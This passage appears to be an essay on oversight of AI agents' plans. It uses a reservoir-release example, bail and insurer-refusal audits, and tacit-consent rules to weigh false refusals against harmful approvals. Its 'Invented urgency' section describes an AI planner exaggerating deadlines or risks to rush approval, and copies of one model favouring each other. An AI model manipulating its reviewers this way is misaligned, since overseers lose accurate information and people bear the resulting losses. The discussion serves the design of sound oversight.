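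The expected costs, in millions, are

release now: 2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 40 = 3.6

refuse: 0.2 × 40 = 8

wait: 0.2 × (2 + 0.5 × 40) = 4.4

The reviewer should approve the release even though there will probably be no storm. Waiting would be better only if a late release failed in fewer than 40% of storms.

She could also approve half of the release now and the other half only if the forecast confirms a storm. If this leaves a flood in 25% of storms, the cost is

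release half: 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 0.25 × 40) = 3.2

which is the lowest of the four. If it left a flood in more than 30% of storms, releasing everything now would be cheaper.

The estimate of 20% may itself be wrong, so the reviewer should try other values.

| Answer | Cost if a storm is 10% likely | 20% likely | 30% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Refuse | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
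| Wait for the forecast | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| Release half now | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

Refusal is the worst answer in every column, so a reviewer can rule it out without knowing whether the chance is 10% or 30%. Releasing half is the best answer in every column, though only by a small margin at 10% and 30%.

Suppose the failure rate of a release rises steadily from 20% now to 50% in 12 hours, or 2.5 percentage points an hour. With a 20% chance of a storm and 40 million in damage if the release fails and the storm comes, each hour of delay adds 0.2 × 0.025 × 40, or 0.2 million, to the expected damage. Waiting for a certain forecast saves 2 million of water in the 80% of cases with no storm, or 1.6 million on average. It is therefore worth waiting up to eight hours for the forecast. The rule for when to launch superintelligence involves the same kind of balance.

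An hour when the plan sits unread also costs 200,000, and the reviewer learns nothing from it. After three such hours, the town has lost 600,000 on average, which would pay for a second reviewer. The opportunity also expires, because without a better forecast the release is worthwhile only while it would fail in fewer than 75% of storms. On these figures, that will be true for the next 22 hours.

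The example makes waiting look better than it usually is, because real forecasts are never certain. If the later forecast missed one storm in ten and gave a false alarm one time in ten when no storm was coming, waiting would cost about 4.9 million instead of 4.4 million. The totals also don't show who bears the losses. Farmers might lose the water while the town gains the protection, so the forecaster should list each group's losses as well as the sum.

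### What a refused plan cannot show

If the reviewer refuses the release and a storm then causes a flood, nobody will see whether the release would have prevented it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which a reviewer's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates this problem with bail. When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court finds out whether he returns for his hearing. If the judge keeps him in jail, the court can't learn whether he would have returned on his own. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem is common wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out.

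An AI reviewer trained on past decisions would also have outcomes only for approved plans, so it would learn which of those went wrong but never which refused plans would have gone well. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains the same limit in models trained on the observed outcomes of defendants. Such a model predicts only how defendants whom judges were willing to release would behave, though its users think it applies to defendants in general.

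Researchers can partly solve this problem if some judges are more lenient than others and cases are assigned to them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100 much like them. Researchers use an algorithm to choose ten more people to detain from the lenient judge's 90, then count how many of the remaining 80 failed to return to court. If fewer did so than among the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge while releasing as many people. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that algorithms have outperformed some judges when compared by this method, called contraction. But researchers learn nothing from it about the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained.

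In a study of New York City bail decisions, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* Researchers can therefore find errors in a reviewer's judgement even when many outcomes are missing.

Estimating what refused plans would have done may be harder when the reviewers are AIs. If copies of one model review every plan, an organisation cannot compare them with a more lenient reviewer, and they may all refuse the same kind of plan every time. Researchers have suggested assuming that cases reviewers consistently reject would have turned out badly. That assumption would have marked every new heart drug awaiting FDA approval between 1968 and 1972 as a failure. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) warns that every method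 of filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. An organisation can avoid some of this guesswork by using several different reviewers, setting some to be more lenient and assigning plans to them at random.

### Looking for wrong refusals

The easiest remedy is to record what the forecaster expected to happen after a plan was refused and check whether it did. Sometimes another organisation carries out a similar plan, much as Britain approved drugs that Americans were still waiting for. But the plans that others carry out won't be a random sample of those refused, so their results can't provide a reliable error rate.

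A second review of a random sample of refusals can estimate what share were wrong. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans within Medicare, the US federal health programme mainly for older people. They often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. For its report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) drew a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every case, and doctors examined some of the medical records. From these reviews, the inspector general estimated that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

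The audit also found two common causes. Some insurers applied criteria that were not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others said a request lacked documents when the patient's existing records were sufficient. The government has since carried out all three of the audit's recommendations, but did not finish the last until July 2025. A reviewer of AI plans could likewise invent requirements or overlook evidence already in the file.

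Appealed refusals are a poor substitute for a random sample of refusals. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of refusals in 2024, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals they reconsidered. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is weak evidence about the refusals that nobody appealed.

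HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) shows how uncertain the error rate among refusals can be. Insurers refused 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals and won 95% of the appeals, so insurers reversed about 17% of all refusals. The error rate could be anywhere from about 17%, if every unappealed refusal was right, to about 99%, if every one was wrong. This range assumes that each reversal corrected a mistake, but some may have come after a missing document arrived.

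Selective labels limit even a random audit. The second reviewers in the 2019 sample could judge whether a request met the rules, but not whether the treatment would have helped. If both reviewers share a bias, the second will confirm the first one's mistakes.

An organisation can test its refusals by carrying out a random sample of the refused plans. Suppose the benefit of a good plan is 3, the harm of a bad one is 1, and reviewers refuse 1,000 plans because they think each has a 20% chance of being good. The break-even chance is 25%, so if the reviewers are right, each plan tried would lose 0.2 on average, and trying 50 would lose about 10. But if the true chance is 40%, each refusal gives up an average of 0.6, and refusing all 1,000 plans gives up 600. Fifty trials would usually show the difference, since about 20 would succeed instead of 10. Such trials make sense only for plans with small,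 recoverable harms, so an organisation cannot use them to check its refusals of the most dangerous plans.

Organisations should use the results when they score their reviewers. Hossain and colleagues measured approvals of harmless requests as well as unsafe ones because an approval screen can look safer by making people reject everything. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 randomly assigned plans, and auditors check a fifth of their refusals.

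| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful approvals | 9 | 2 |
| Plans refused | 100 | 400 |
| Refusals audited | 20 | 80 |
| Audited refusals found wrong | 5 | 40 |
| Estimated false refusals | 25 | 200 |

Someone who counted only harmful approvals would promote B. If a harmful approval does ten times as much harm as a false refusal, A's mistakes add up to 115 units of harm and B's to 220. B does better only if a harmful approval is more than 25 times as bad as a false refusal. The score should also include the harm from each reviewer's delays, or both A and B could improve their scores by leaving difficult plans undecided.

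### When the deadline passes without an answer

A reviewer may still miss the deadline, so the system needs a default, and governments have tried several. In Britain, Hillingdon Council's *Tacit consent* tells applicants for many licences that they can act as though the council had approved their application if it misses its deadline. The rule comes from a European Union directive. In Spain, silence can count as approval ("positive silence") or refusal ("negative silence"), according to the European e-Justice Portal's *Other relevant rules on appeals, remedies and access to justice*.

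Automatically approving a plan when officials miss a deadline gives them a reason to answer on time, but they may do so by refusing it hastily. Texas passed a law in 2019 that gives cities 30 days to decide on many land development plans and 15 days on resubmitted ones. Johnson explains in *New Texas Legislation Sets ‘Shot Clock’ for Development Reviews* that a plan is approved automatically if the city does not act in time. An older rule had already set a 30-day limit for plats, the maps that divide land into plots. In *HB 3167*, Ramos and Killen (2020) report a complaint that some authorities had got around that limit by refusing applications with generic comments. FDA reviewers could also meet their deadlines by refusing applications.

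One remedy is to require specific reasons. Another Texas law, on wireless equipment, requires a city that refuses a complete application to cite the rules on which it based the refusal (Public.Law, *Tex. Local Gov't Code Section 284.154*). An AI reviewer could likewise be required to name the predicted harm and the step in the plan that would cause it. It might still invent a reason, but a specific reason is easier for an auditor to check.

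Deadlines can also make review less flexible. City of Arlington's *Arlington to Implement Changes Driven by New State Laws* says that developers used to submit plans at any time and resubmit them repeatedly after receiving comments. Under the 2019 law, the city planned to accept applications only during limited periods. The city also worried that projects might win automatic approval before anyone had studied their effects. This evidence consists of a city's expectations and a second-hand complaint, and does not measure how often automatic approval causes harm or how much time it saves.

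British councils limit the risk in two ways. Knowsley Council's *Tacit consent* says that the rule applies only to complete applications, so an applicant can't gain approval by leaving out the difficult parts. Silence also never counts as approval for applications that could affect public safety, public health, animal welfare or the environment. This exception makes less sense when blocking a proposal can also cause danger. The reservoir plan affects public safety whether or not the reviewer approves it, and a rule that blocked it by default would put the town at greater risk.

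Eliantonio (2020) explains in *Silence of the EU Authorities* that when an EU institution fails to act, its silence counts as neither yes nor no, but the person affected can ask the Court of Justice to review the failure. A court would be far too slow to help during a storm, but a system for approving AI plans can pass an unanswered request to another reviewer who is on duty.

Suppose the first reviewer of the reservoir plan has four hours to respond and doesn't. The expected cost is 8 million if silence counts as refusal, and 4.4 million if it counts as approval and the release starts after four hours. If the plan goes to a second reviewer who approves it an hour later, the cost is 4.6 million. The extra hour is worth the additional 0.2 million if, say, the second reviewer has a 5% chance of catching a mistake that would do 10 million in damage.

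Automatic approval also has a danger that may not appear under permit laws, since few builders can submit hundreds of plans in a night. An AI planner could, and some of its plans would then be approved because nobody had time to read them. A reviewer's silence should count as approval only for actions that are easy to reverse, and only for a limited number of them. Where both action and inaction could do lasting harm, it is safer to pass the plan to another reviewer, if one is available. If nobody is, the default could be the partial plan the forecaster rates best, such as releasing half of the water.

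### Invented urgency

The main objection to counting delay is that a planner can exploit it. If reviewers approve faster when an opportunity is about to expire, a planner can get faster approval by saying that every opportunity is. Even without intending to deceive anyone, it may learn that requests with deadlines do better if its developers reward it for winning approvals.

Suppose late releases from the reservoir would fail in 25% of storms, but the planner says 50%. Waiting would cost 2.4 million, but the reviewer thinks it would cost 4.4 million, so they release everything now for 3.6 million. The exaggeration costs an average of 1.2 million. Exaggerating the chance of a storm can also do harm. If the true chance is 10% and the planner says 20%, the reviewer again releases the water immediately, although waiting would have cost 0.6 million less.

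A deadline is no reason to approve a plan that the forecaster expects to do more harm than good. The loss from delay matters when the reviewer compares approving now with waiting, but not when the reviewer compares approving now with refusing. A false deadline is dangerous because it can stop the reviewer from waiting for evidence that would have revealed the harm.

For this reason, the estimate of delay should come from an independent forecaster who gains nothing from an approval. For the reservoir, she would use weather records and tests of the gates, and treat the planner's description as a claim to check. Hossain and colleagues' approval system works on a similar principle, since its monitor records what an agent does and never relies on the agent's account. Independence will be hard to achieve if the planner and the forecaster are copies of the same AI, because they may make the same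 mistakes or favour each other. Drexler calls for diverse and independent evaluators, but does not explain how to ensure their independence.

Health insurers judge whether a request is urgent separately from whether to approve it. Under federal rules, a request is generally urgent if the normal wait could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or ability to recover fully. In 2025, insurers had 72 hours to decide urgent requests and about two weeks to decide others. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large Medicare Advantage insurers refused 10% of urgent requests and 12% of ordinary ones, though the two groups of patients may have needed different treatments.

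Exaggerating a plan's urgency harms other people even if urgency only affects the order of review. Wang and colleagues note that when only the human reviewer can settle each request and nothing else can proceed in the meantime, she should first answer the request that would lose the most from delay. Suppose each review takes an hour, plan A loses 1 unit an hour and plan B loses 2. If she reviews B first, the total loss is 4 units. If A's planner claims to be losing 3 units an hour and she reviews A first, the total loss is 5.

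Planners can also create real urgency by requesting approval late. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early and working while it waits for the answer. A reviewer should record when the planner first identified the need for approval. If it did so on Monday but requested approval an hour before a Friday deadline, the deadline may be genuine, but the planner is responsible for most of the rush.

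Someone also has to check claims of urgency afterwards. Claims about storms are fairly easy to test because the reviewer's decision doesn't affect whether a storm arrives. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance on 50 occasions, there should be about ten storms. If the true chance is 10%, there will be five or fewer about 62% of the time. An accurate 20% forecast would produce that result only about 5% of the time. So it could take 50 plans or more to catch a forecaster who states double the true risk.

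Claims about how soon an opportunity will expire are harder to check. If reviewers always approve before the deadline, nobody finds out whether a later approval would have worked. This is the selective labels problem in reverse, because the missing outcomes belong to the plans that reviewers approved in time. To test such claims, reviewers would have to let some deadlines pass on purpose, choosing at random among plans for which a missed deadline would do little harm.

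The same records can reveal a forecaster who understates the effects of delay to make slow reviews look harmless. They could also justify faster reviews for reliable planners. KFF describes insurers that exempt some doctors from prior authorization because reviewers nearly always approve their requests. For AI planners, the exemption should depend on how often their forecasts come true, since a planner could also get a high approval rate by exaggerating.

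### Parts with evidence behind them

The procedure is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The evidence for its parts varies. Health insurers' refusals have gone through a random audit, and researchers have measured false blocks by automated permission checks on coding agents.

Hossain and colleagues tested both their monitor and the screens it produces. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 points at which an agent was about to break the user's instructions. When it could also stop actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of harmless work. In this test, the monitor also blocked any action whose effects it could not determine. That default is reasonable for sending a file, but at the reservoir it would block the release if a sensor broke.

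Wang and colleagues tested a method for ordering reviews that estimates how much each task in a pair would delay the other. In their 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. It cut costs by 18 to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask, and also had the lowest average cost in a small study with real language models. But the method takes the delay cost of each task as given, so it does not protect against a planner that makes one up.

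Nobody has yet shown that an independent forecaster can estimate the losses from delay well enough to improve decisions about AI plans. Researchers could start with historical reservoir records, give forecasters only the information available at the time, ask them to estimate the losses from each possible decision, and compare the forecasts with the rainfall and floods that followed. They would still need engineers' models to estimate what would have happened if the operators had set the gates differently.
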